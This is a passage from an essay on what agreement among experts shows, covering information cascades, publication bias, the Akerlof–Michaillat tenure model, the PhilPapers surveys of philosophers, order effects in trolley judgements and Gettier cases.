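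The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín suspects that this reasoning is circular, because we use claims that have lasted to decide how diverse a scientific community must be, and then use that standard to predict which claims will last. Vickers replies that we can identify some facts without relying on how many scientists agree. For example, satellites now measure the movement of the continents. We can use such facts to check which communities were reliable, and then trust similar communities about other things.

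### When nobody can check

This reply works only if we can check some of a community's conclusions in another way. Vickers goes further in Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*. He infers from cases such as the double-helix structure of DNA that we can trust a solid international consensus even about things we may never be able to observe.

If a field's methods have led to conclusions that later tests confirmed, we have some reason to trust its agreement on claims that can't be tested. Most geologists accepted continental drift before satellites could measure it, so their methods led them to the truth without that check. We trust a thermometer between two temperatures at which we have tested it, and we may likewise trust geologists about movements too ancient for satellites to have recorded. The inference weakens as the methods and subject become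 less like those in the tested cases.

The record is also less informative than it looks. Vickers chose his thirty examples to illustrate established facts, not as a random sample of claims that had passed his test. Even if they were a random sample, a test that was wrong 10% of the time would produce thirty successes in a row about 4% of the time. And when later observation cannot check a claim, "never overturned" means only that scientists still believe it, which could be equally true of a false claim.

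In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, Alai asks why a 95% consensus among scientists should be a sign of truth. Vickers's main answer is that science rewards critics, so more than 5% of scientists would express doubt if there were room for it. But he admits that scientists may also agree because others do, and in the end he relies on the historical record. Alai thinks this record is not enough, because if social pressure alone could produce such a consensus, past successes would be a poor guide to future ones.

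Alai looks for a better explanation in risky predictions. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of the position that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from Newton's theory. A random guess would have come that close only once in 180 times, so Alai puts the probability that the assumptions behind the calculation were true at 179 in 180. That inference confuses the chance that a false theory would succeed with the chance that a successful theory is false. The second also depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, if a true theory was certain to succeed, such a success would raise a theory's probability from 0.20 to about 0.98, but from 0.01 to only about 0.65. Le Verrier later used Newton's theory to predict another planet, inside the orbit of Mercury, but no such planet exists. Alai accepts that a successful prediction seldom shows which parts of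 a theory are true.

Still, such predictions give scientists a reason to agree that is connected to the truth. Some scholars in the humanities have such predictions too. Blegen's tablet was a risky test of Ventris's decipherment of Linear B. Editors of ancient texts guess what a damaged passage originally said, and papyri discovered later have confirmed some of their guesses and refuted others. These results help show how far to trust editors about passages for which no papyrus has turned up.

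Philosophers, literary critics, and lawyers who argue about what the law ought to be rarely get such a check. Miller's conditions are still useful, because an outsider can ask whether the scholars mean the same thing by their words, whether their arguments are separate, and whether they share an interest in the conclusion. But even a consensus that meets these conditions doesn't show whether the scholars have found the truth or share a mistaken standard. Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority view is probably true if each scholar is right 55% of the time and probably false if each is right 45% of the time, and nobody has measured which is the case. Whether philosophers as a group do better than chance is in dispute.

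A diverse group can still agree on a mistake when its members share inadequate standards of evidence. The physicians who followed Galen and bled their patients included Christians, Muslims and Jews, writing in several languages, but their shared standards did not include counting how many patients recovered with and without the treatment. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled later, and found that bleeding did far less good than his colleagues believed.

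## How can a field come to agree on something false?

Galen's followers went on bleeding patients because they shared a poor standard of evidence. But unbiased people who weigh the evidence correctly can also agree on something false. This can happen when they judge one after another and each sees the earlier conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

### Following earlier choices

Suppose that scholars decide in turn whether to accept a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and each can see what everyone before them chose. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out what happens in this situation.

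The first scholar follows her own evidence, so the second can infer it from her choice. He makes the same choice if his evidence agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. Suppose both accept the claim. The third scholar knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did too, which outweighs any unfavourable evidence of her own. She therefore accepts the claim whatever her evidence is. The fourth scholar learns nothing new from her choice, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an *informational cascade*.

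One time in nine, the first two scholars both have misleading evidence, and everyone after them copies their wrong answer. Another one time in nine, only the first scholar's evidence is misleading, but the second scholar's coin toss favors the first's choice, and everyone again follows. If the first two choose differently, the third starts afresh with the same chances. In the long run, the scholars settle on the wrong answer 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. A scholar who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so the agreement of a thousand scholars is hardly better evidence than the opinion of one. If 101 of them had voted without seeing one another's choices, their majority would have been right over 99.9% of the time, by Condorcet's theorem.

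Each scholar in a cascade makes the best choice she can for herself, but her own evidence never reaches the others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a little overconfidence can therefore help the group. If scholars broke ties by trusting their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, they would settle on the wrong answer only 20% of the time. An eminent scholar who speaks first can do harm. If her evidence is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, the second scholar will follow her, and the whole field will rest on one opinion. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this risk.

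Cascades are also fragile. After two acceptances, the odds in favour of the claim are 5 to 2, and they stay there however many more people accept it. If someone then publishes one piece of unfavourable evidence, as strong as a single scholar's, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next scholar will reject the claim if her own evidence is also unfavourable. So a consensus that has lasted through much new public evidence is probably not just a cascade. A long-lived consensus is less reassuring in a field where new evidence seldom appears.

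Bikhchandani and colleagues think scientific theories can spread this way, since even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory. Their main medical example is the removal of children's tonsils, which surgeons did routinely for decades without support from controlled studies. In 1938, surgeons in some parts of England did the operation half as often as the national average, and in others three times as often. Investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. This fits a cascade, but doctors might also have shared an opinion because they had trained under the same teachers.

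The cascade model is less suited to specialists who publish their reasons. If people can see one another's evidence, they eventually settle on the right answer. Even if they see only one another's choices, a cascade need not form when those choices are finely graded enough to reveal what each person knows. The model better describes a lecturer who chooses a theory for an introductory course because other lecturers teach it, or a referee who knows that another journal has already rejected a paper.

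### Results that nobody publishes

Scholars who read the evidence for themselves can still go wrong if the published evidence is not a fair sample. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a field in which researchers test a claim repeatedly. They publish every result that supports it but only some that count against it. Readers start out undecided and update their opinion by Bayes' rule after each publication, without allowing for the missing results. Once they are sure enough, for instance 99.9% sure, they treat the claim as a fact and stop testing it. If their estimate of its probability falls below 0.1%, they reject it.

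Suppose that a test supports a false claim 5% of the time and fails to support a true one 40% of the time. A supporting result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12, and a contrary result multiplies them by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. If researchers test a false claim 1,000 times, they will get about 50 supporting results and 950 contrary ones, and readers who see all of them will soon reject the claim. But if researchers publish only a tenth of the contrary results, readers will see 50 supporting results and 95 contrary ones. One supporting result and two contrary ones together roughly double the odds, so readers will become more confident in the false claim as research continues.

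With these error rates, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim is likely to become an accepted fact unless contrary results are at least 20% as likely to be published as supporting ones. True claims nearly always become accepted too, so acceptance does little to distinguish true claims from false ones. The actual ratio can be lower than 20%. In a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 37 of 38 positive trials had been published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials had been published as negative. Another five negative trials had been published as if they were positive.

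A stricter standard of proof may not help. If tests support a false claim 25% of the time and researchers publish less than about 30% of contrary results, a stricter standard makes readers more likely to accept the claim. A strict standard gives publication bias more time to take effect, while a few early contrary results may be enough to settle the question under a lax one. The problem is worse if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that worked, because tests then support false claims more often than readers assume.

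Some forces make a field less likely to accept a false claim. Once people take a claim for granted, a contrary result is surprising and so easier to publish. For example, biologists once proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies have more success in mating. The first papers all reported a strong effect, but later a growing share found none. In the model, making contrary results easier to publish in this way greatly reduces the number of false claims that become accepted facts, but does not eliminate them.

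Nissen and colleagues were writing about experiments, but philosophers publish differently. They routinely publish objections to famous claims. It is harder to publish a paper about a failed attempt to refute one, although such failures would support the claim. The missing results in philosophy may therefore often be favourable ones. Literary critics are closer to the model when they try a theory on a novel, find that it reveals nothing, and move on to another novel.

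### A bias towards one's own school

In both models people form their own opinions about a claim, but in the model in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018), nobody changes their mind, and a theory spreads only if its supporters get tenure. One of two competing theories describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Established scholars train students, who adopt their teacher's theory and later apply for tenure. A randomly chosen established scholar decides each case. Successful candidates train students of their own, and the others leave the field.

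The probability that unbiased evaluators deny tenure to a candidate who holds the better theory is α, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the field's *significance*. The probability that they deny it to a candidate who holds the worse theory is the field's *power*. Power is higher than significance because a better theory helps people do better research, but the difference may be small where evidence is scarce. The probability that a candidate with the worse theory gets tenure is β, which equals 1 − power.

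Now suppose evaluators have a bias ε towards their own school. Those who hold the better theory reject their own school's candidates with probability (1 − ε)α and accept the other school's with probability (1 − ε)β. Those who hold the worse theory reject the better school's candidates with probability (1 + ε)α and accept their own with probability (1 + ε)β.

Let s be the share of established scholars who hold the better theory, which is also the chance that a candidate's evaluator holds it. On average, a candidate with the better theory gets tenure with probability

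1 − α[1 + ε(1 − 2s)],

and a candidate with the worse theory gets it with probability

β[1 + ε(1 − 2s)].

The two schools train students at the same rate and retire at the same rate, so the better theory gains ground only if the first probability is larger. That is the case when

(α + β)[1 + ε(1 − 2s)] < 1.

This condition is hardest to meet when s is close to zero, because nearly every evaluator then belongs to the worse school. The square bracket is then almost 1 + ε, so the better theory is sure to win, however few supporters it starts with, only if (α + β)(1 + ε) is at most 1. Replacing β with 1 − power and rearranging gives

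power ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

If power is lower than this, the better theory dies out whenever its initial share is below

s* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ (ε(α + β))].

For example, let α be 0.5 and ε be 0.1, so that a candidate with the better theory faces a 45% chance of rejection by her own school and 55% by the other. The better theory is sure to win if power is at least 0.5 + 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.59. Suppose that power is only 0.55. The chances of tenure then depend on how many established scholars already hold the better theory:

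| Share holding the better theory | Chance of tenure with the better theory | Chance of tenure with the worse theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 54% | 41% |

The two chances are equal when the better theory's share is about 24%. If it starts below that, it loses ground in each generation and eventually disappears. The school with the worse theory wins because its members judge most of the candidates, even though they are no more biased than their rivals.

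In *Beetles*, an earlier version of the model, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) compare this to University of Chicago experiments in which entomologists put two species of beetle into jars of flour. One species always died out, but it was not always the less fit one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species became more common tended to become more common still.

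### Does weak evidence only slow the truth down?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that social scientists weed out false theories more slowly because they lack experiments, but that they still weed them out. He also took the "continued use and acceptance" of the theory that firms maximize profits as a sign that it was sound. Akerlof and Michaillat agree that the better theory always wins in the end if a field has no bias. But in the worked example without bias, the better theory would take nearly 900 years to grow from 10% of the field to 90% if each established scholar trained one candidate every ten years.

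With even a slight bias, a weak enough test can keep the better theory from ever winning. Continued acceptance is then poor evidence that a theory is true, because a worse theory can also stay accepted after driving out its rival. Better tests can help the better theory recover while it still has supporters. In the example, if it has fallen to 10%, it starts to recover once the test's power rises above about 0.57. But some fields may never get much better tests. Michaillat points out in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* that anthropologists study small populations and that macroeconomists can hardly run experiments on whole countries.

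### Cases from astronomy, economics and medicine

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four historical cases. Copernicus published his theory that the earth goes round the sun in 1543 but won few converts for almost a century. Within eight years, Erasmus Reinhold used Copernicus's methods in new astronomical tables, though he did not believe that the earth moved. The theory spread quickly only after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were hard to reconcile with the old system.

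In 1887, the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker argued that a country's capacity to produce could outgrow what people were willing and able to buy. Economists generally accepted that supply creates its own demand, and a Harvard professor dismissed Crocker's idea as absurd. Economists took such ideas seriously only after the Great Depression and John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936).

Doctors had better tests than these economists but made little use of them. Pierre Louis had found that the death rate was 76% higher among pneumonia patients bled early than among those bled later. In the 1860s, John Hughes Bennett reported treating 105 pneumonia patients in Edinburgh without bleeding and with no deaths, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. His patients may have differed from the earlier ones, but the gap was large enough to warrant a proper trial. In 1942, a leading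 medical textbook still recommended local bleeding for some patients. The historian John Harley Warner found that nineteenth-century doctors thought it wrong to give up treatments they trusted because of "somebody else's numbers".

William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer, in the United States in 1892. In 1961, George Crile published figures showing that patients lived no longer after it than after much less drastic surgery, but it still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in 1968. A randomized trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981.

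These cases show that false views can last a long time and that good tests can overturn them if people are willing to use the tests. They are weaker evidence that biased promotion made the views last. The doctors Warner describes distrusted statistics, which could have kept bleeding in use even if they had no bias against rivals. Akerlof and Michaillat also had to choose cases where the truth eventually came out, because nobody can list the false theories a field still accepts.

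There is more direct evidence from the life sciences, where Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied fields in which a star researcher had died early. After the death, the star's collaborators published about 20% less in the field, and other researchers published about 8% more. Much of the increase came from newcomers to the field, whose papers were often highly cited. This suggests that an established group can keep others out, but it isn't evidence that the group's theory was false.

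### How much depends on the assumptions?

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody changes sides. Akerlof and Michaillat took it from Thomas Kuhn, who quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. But Kuhn also wrote that few of Antoine Lavoisier's contemporaries took more than a decade to conclude that his theory of combustion fitted the observations better than its rival. Most of a generation doesn't retire within a decade, so many established chemists must have changed their minds.

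Akerlof and Michaillat relaxed the assumption in the 2017 version by letting some students take up the rival theory. If few do, the worse theory can still win, although a minority still holds the better one. If many do, and power is greater than α, the better theory ends up with a majority, whatever share it started with. In this version, students leave both schools at the same rate. If good arguments persuade more of them to leave the worse school, the better theory has a further advantage.

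The other assumptions matter less than one might expect. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the worse theory can still win if a committee decides each case instead of a single evaluator. A committee may even make it harder for a minority's theory to win. If 10% of scholars hold the better theory, a randomly chosen evaluator has a 10% chance of holding it, but its supporters have only about a 3% chance of forming the majority on a random committee of three.

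The two schools can also differ in how biased they are. Whether a small minority can grow depends almost entirely on the majority's bias, since the minority judges hardly anyone. If supporters of the worse theory are unbiased, the better theory will win even if its supporters are biased. A school can also win by training more students. In the worked example, an unbiased field would still end up with the worse theory if that theory's supporters trained over 11% more students than their rivals.

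### Would the model describe philosophy or literary studies?

Akerlof and Michaillat apply their model to the sciences and, in the 2017 version, to promotion within organizations such as companies. Applying it to the humanities extends it further. The model can describe a false consensus there only if one of the competing views is closer to the truth. That is plausible for some philosophical questions, such as whether an argument is valid, but critics may doubt it for readings of Blake's tiger. If neither view is closer to the truth, power equals α and the threshold is one half. Bias alone then spreads whichever view more than half of the established scholars hold at the start, until the critics agree on it.

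Students would also have to keep their teachers' views, and evaluators would have to favour candidates who agree with them. Akerlof and Michaillat cite Michèle Lamont's finding that academics favour people from their own school of thought. Philosophers, however, often admire a clever defence of a view they reject. A department that hires for skill in argument, regardless of the conclusions, will have little bias, but it will also have little power, because skilful people can defend false views well. With no bias and power equal to α, each view keeps the share it started with.

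Finally, candidates would need to face evaluators drawn from the whole field. Schools with their own departments and journals may mostly judge their own members. If each school judged only its own members in the worked example, candidates with the better theory would get tenure 55% of the time and those with the worse theory 49.5%, whatever each school's share of the field. The better theory would then gain ground even from a tiny minority. But once the better theory had 90% of the field, the worse one would decline more slowly than under shared evaluation, where its candidates would get tenure only 41% of the time.

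## What does agreement among philosophers show?

The tenure model assumes that philosophers keep their teachers' views, which is hard to observe directly. But David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed large numbers of philosophers about their views for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. The answers show how much philosophers agree and give some idea of how often they change their minds.

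### The PhilPapers surveys

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers asked the members of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in the English-speaking world, 30 questions, and 931 philosophers responded. Each question offered two to four answers, such as theism or atheism. People could accept an answer, lean towards it, or give another response, such as that the question was too unclear. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers repeated these questions and added 70 more. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who teach in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of the other 60.

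In the 2009 survey of philosophers, more than 80% agreed that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it. No other answer had that much support. Three others had more than 70%: that science describes the world roughly as it is, that there is no God, and that people can know some things without relying on experience. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60%.

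Philosophers were similarly divided in 2020. These are some of the results, counting everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it:

| Question | Leading answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 80% | No, only minds and ideas exist, 7% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
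| Is there a God? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if determinism is true, 59% | Yes, but only if determinism is false, 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes, 44% | No, 41% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32% |

Apart from a question about which beings are conscious, the answer on abortion was the only one to pass 80%.

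Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 results with those from 100 similar departments in 2020. Few views had gained or lost much. Support for classical logic fell from 52% to 40%, but its rivals gained less than two points. Most of the loss went to "other" responses, perhaps partly because the new survey made it easier to endorse several answers. The comparison counted such responses as "other". The share who thought that the standard for knowing something is the same in every conversation fell from 31% to 21%. The objective view of aesthetic value led by six points in 2009 and was tied in 2020.

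Among philosophers who took both surveys, the share holding each view changed even less, with most shifts under two percentage points. This fits the tenure model's assumption fairly well, although these are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out. Some of the change in departments seems to have come from younger philosophers who were not in the first survey.

The results depend somewhat on who replied. Most figures barely changed when Bourget and Chalmers adjusted them for respondents' gender and specialism, but the share who thought that no contradiction can be true dropped from 54% to 45%. The results also depend on which philosophers count as experts. Among those who chose between theism and atheism, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion chose theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. So an outsider who wants to defer to the experts about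 God will get opposite answers from the specialists and the rest of the profession. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

### Does philosophy need to converge?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) concluded from the first survey and other evidence that philosophers have converged less on the truth about their big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have over the same period. He did not deny that philosophy has made progress.

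A single survey cannot show whether philosophers are converging, and nobody surveyed them in 1809 or 1909. Chalmers therefore compared two old lists of problems. David Hilbert set 23 problems for mathematicians in 1900, and Chalmers counted about ten as solved and seven as partly solved. Philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Hilbert believed that every definite mathematical problem could be solved, whereas Russell chose problems for an introduction to philosophy and thought that some might be beyond human powers. Still, it would be hard to draw up a list of big philosophical questions from 1900 and find that philosophers have settled nearly half of them.

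Chalmers attributes the lack of agreement to how easily philosophers can reject a premise, usually without much embarrassment. A mathematician who denies an axiom, or a chemist who denies a well-replicated observation, loses a lot of credibility. But a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can work backwards to find a premise to deny, and colleagues will still take the resulting position seriously. Arguments therefore tend to produce more sophisticated versions of the old views. Philosophers agree more often on negative claims, because a single counterexample may be enough to refute a definition.

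Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, holds that philosophers are still working on the problems of the earliest Greek thinkers and have made no progress. Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers have settled many earlier questions, but that new questions with the same names have taken their place. In his view, "the mind–body problem" is a series of problems, some of them solved, although it looks like a single problem that has gone unsolved since antiquity.

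Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, question whether progress requires agreement. One argument that it does is that experts are no longer justified in their views once they find that equally able colleagues disagree, and that there is no progress without justified views. Dellsén and colleagues find it plausible that disagreement removes justification, but they reject the claim that progress requires it. If researchers in a field with a dismal record finally reach the right answer, they have surely made progress, even though the record gives them little reason to trust that answer.

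The second argument is that a divided field has no collective answer, and so cannot have advanced towards the truth. Dellsén and colleagues reply with an example in which a field counts as having an answer once 80% of its experts accept it. If support for a true theory rises from 75% to 85%, the field has made progress, and it would be odd to deny that a rise from 65% to 75% was also progress. Progress can even increase disagreement. If everyone holds a false theory and half of them then move to a better one, the field becomes evenly split, but half its members are closer to the truth than before.

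These replies are convincing about what progress is, but Dellsén and colleagues accept that disagreement can make it hard to tell which changes are progress. If half the members of a united field adopt a new theory, an outsider cannot tell from the numbers whether it is better or worse than the old one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether they should want to converge. When Bourget and Chalmers asked in 2020 which aim of philosophy is most important, 56% of respondents chose understanding and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) imagines two large and long-lived communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the central questions and argues only about details. In the other, nothing stays settled for long, and some people argue that they themselves do not exist. Helton thinks that something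 must be wrong with the first community, while the second might be ideal. Helton concludes that either convergence conflicts with good philosophy, or philosophers' present methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge however long they use them.

The example leaves open how the first community came to agree. Readers may suspect conformity, since large groups have often come to agree on such questions that way. If its members had instead found proofs like those of Galen's geometers, their agreement would be admirable. Helton answers that it is extremely hard to imagine philosophers reaching agreement in a healthy way by anything like their current methods. That seems right, but it supports the second possibility, that the methods are inadequate, at least as well as it supports the first.

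In a paper for the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, Lewis Ross proposes a different way to look for progress. According to LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Ross starts from the fact that philosophers now divide their labour as scientists do, breaking big questions into many small ones and publishing thousands of papers on them. But they are notoriously unwilling to take one another's findings on trust, and most of the papers seem to add to the disagreement. This looks absurd, because there is little point in dividing up the work if nobody relies on anyone else's share.

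Ross suggests that philosophical progress happens in small research communities, not in the profession as a whole. Members can reasonably rely on one another's work. For example, philosophers who already agree that only welfare matters morally can use a colleague's result about how to measure welfare without first refuting every other theory of ethics. Ross also thinks that many big questions may in a sense already have answers, because one community may have found the right answer even if the rest of the profession rejects it.

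This gives philosophers a reason to divide their labour, but an outsider still has to choose between rival communities, as Galen's contemporaries had to choose between sects. When a member of one community builds on a colleague's work, that is evidence that the work is sound given their shared assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true.

### Would agreement be a sign of truth?

Smith (2024) argues in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that, for many questions, agreement among philosophers would give us no reason to believe the view they agreed on. The argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires voters to be independent and, on average, right more than half the time.

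Smith is not very worried about independence. Philosophers read one another's work, but they seldom adopt a view just because a famous colleague holds it, and journals reward them for saying something new. Smith is more worried about whether philosophers are right often enough, because people tend to look for, produce and favour evidence for what they already believe, which psychologists call *myside bias*. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own side more convincing. Later researchers found that intelligent people are just as prone to this bias as other people.

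A philosopher who begins with a strong opinion will probably keep it, and so will be right only if it was right to start with. If most philosophers start out right about a question, the majority will be right. This may be so for the existence of the external world, which nearly everyone believes in before studying philosophy. But in general, we can't tell which questions are like this without already knowing the answers.

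Smith considers whether bias should distort answers to abstract and narrow questions less, since students are more likely to arrive with convictions about God or the role of government than about the rules of modal logic. But students can also acquire convictions early in their training. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he and most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in a sharp distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on facts about the world. W. V. Quine, the distinction's best-known critic, taught at Harvard, and most of those who had studied there did not believe in it. The evidence is unlikely to have differed so much between the two universities.

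The argument needs a stronger premise than Smith states. Smith says that agreement is no evidence unless we have good reason to think that philosophers do better than chance. But a reader might think it 70% likely that philosophers are right 55% of the time on some yes-or-no question, and 30% likely that they are right only 45% of the time. If many philosophers judge independently, the majority will almost certainly be right in the first case and wrong in the second. With no other evidence, the reader should then think the majority's answer about 70% likely to be true. Agreement would be no evidence only if the reader thought the two possibilities equally likely.

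There is some reason to think that philosophers' opinions are more accurate than chance. Myside bias tends to preserve people's opinions, whether true or false. If philosophers' starting opinions were no better than chance, and good arguments persuaded undecided people even slightly more often than bad ones, the average philosopher would end up right more than half the time. But most people may start out wrong, as they probably did about slavery in Aristotle's Athens, and arguments may be too weak to make up for it.

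The threshold of one half also applies only to questions with two possible answers. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to questions with more than two. The most popular answer in a large group will probably be right if each person is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. With four options, philosophers who are right 30% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the wrong answers meet this condition.

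So Smith shows that the weight of agreement among philosophers depends on what they believed beforehand, not that their agreement is worthless. If philosophers come to accept a view that most of them used to reject, myside bias cannot explain their agreement, because it would have inclined them to keep rejecting the view.

### The order of the questions

Philosophers often test theories against their judgements about imagined cases, so it matters whether those judgements are stable. In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In 2020, 63% of philosophers said one should turn the trolley, but only 22% said one should push the man.

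In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the order of such cases affects philosophers' judgements about them. They also tested the effect of wording, using a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% of people preferred the certain option when they read that it would save 200 people, but only 22% preferred it when they read that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

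The order and wording of the scenarios substantially affected philosophers' answers, and no less than they affected other academics' answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario or other ways to describe it, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were no less affected.

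Bourget and Chalmers found the same order effect in their 2020 survey. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, about 89% would turn the trolley if they read that case first, but about 78% if they read the footbridge case first. The difference came mainly from philosophers who refused to push the man. Some of them may have wanted to be consistent, having just said that one should not kill one person to save five.

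Eleven points is a large difference, given that the order of the cases should not matter. But most philosophers would turn the trolley whichever case they read first, so the order changed only the size of the majority. Such effects also seem to be uncommon. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear order effect in any. When they then checked every possible pair in the survey, only one other pair showed a strong effect, and it may have been due to chance.

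The order of the cases could matter more outside a survey. Bourget and Chalmers varied it, but teachers usually present the trolley case before the footbridge. If the order shifts students' opinions, it shifts most of them in the same direction, so they will agree partly because of the order. Philosophers could reduce this effect by varying the order in which they teach the cases.

### The Gettier case

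In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Without knowing it, Smith will get the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to say that he knew it.

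Philosophers quickly accepted Gettier's point. Within the year, Michael Clark proposed a repair, which required that knowledge not rest on anything false. Others soon found counterexamples to it and to many later repairs. Roderick Chisholm, whose own definition of knowledge was one of Gettier's targets, came up with another case. A person looking at a field sees a dog that looks just like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The conclusion is true, because a real sheep is out of sight behind a hill.

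This agreement has several merits as evidence. Chisholm and others changed their minds against their own published views, so myside bias does not explain it. Philosophers also do not accept the verdict on Gettier's authority, since anyone can read the case and judge it. And others had thought of similar cases independently before Gettier. Russell gave a version of the broken-watch example in 1948, and in the eighth century the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a fire that someone has just lit to roast meat. The fire is not smoking yet, but the meat has attracted a cloud of insects. A distant observer mistakes the insects for smoke and correctly concludes that there is a fire.

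However, the agreement is less independent than it looks. Most philosophers first encountered a Gettier case in a class where the teacher already thought one answer was correct. Students who disagreed may have concluded that they had misunderstood the case, or that philosophy was not for them.

Philosophers' agreement that knowledge is not simply justified true belief is also less complete than its reputation suggests. Chalmers gives the rejection of that definition as an example of the small, negative claims on which philosophers have largely converged, and he quotes Peter van Inwagen making a similar point. But when about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about the analysis of knowledge in the 2020 survey, 24% accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32% preferred another analysis, and 31% thought that knowledge has no analysis. So about 63% gave an answer that rules out the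 old definition, which is a clear majority but far from a consensus.

The survey did not collect people's reasons, but some of the 24% may understand "justified" so strictly that the belief of the man with the coins does not count as justified. Others may reject the usual verdict that he lacks knowledge. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the old definition might be right even though it conflicts with our judgement of these cases, because a simple and fruitful theory can be worth more than a few intuitions.

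### Do other people share the judgement?

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked whether only Westerners tend to share Gettier's verdict. They gave American students a story about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the students with a Western background, 74% said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car. But 57% of those with an East Asian background, and 61% of those with a background in the Indian subcontinent, said that he really knows it.

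If this difference had held up, philosophers' agreement would have been much weaker evidence, because most of those who agreed had grown up in one culture. But the two smaller groups had only 23 students each, and several later teams failed to find the difference. Edouard Machery and colleagues then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In all four countries, people tended to deny that at least some cases of justified true belief were knowledge. A larger study at 24 sites broadly supported this finding.

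In 2012, however, Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found that most of the non-philosophers they tested attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases, especially when the person's belief rested on real evidence rather than something that only looked like evidence. Philosophers who treat all these cases alike may therefore be relying partly on their own theory.

The cross-cultural studies make it unlikely that the basic judgement is just a product of a Western education, but people everywhere could still share a mistake. Many people, for example, wrongly expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, and their agreement is no evidence about how the ball moves. A shared judgement about Bob is close to decisive if the question is what people mean by "know", but if the question is about knowledge itself, Weatherson could be right to overrule it.

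### Replication in experimental philosophy

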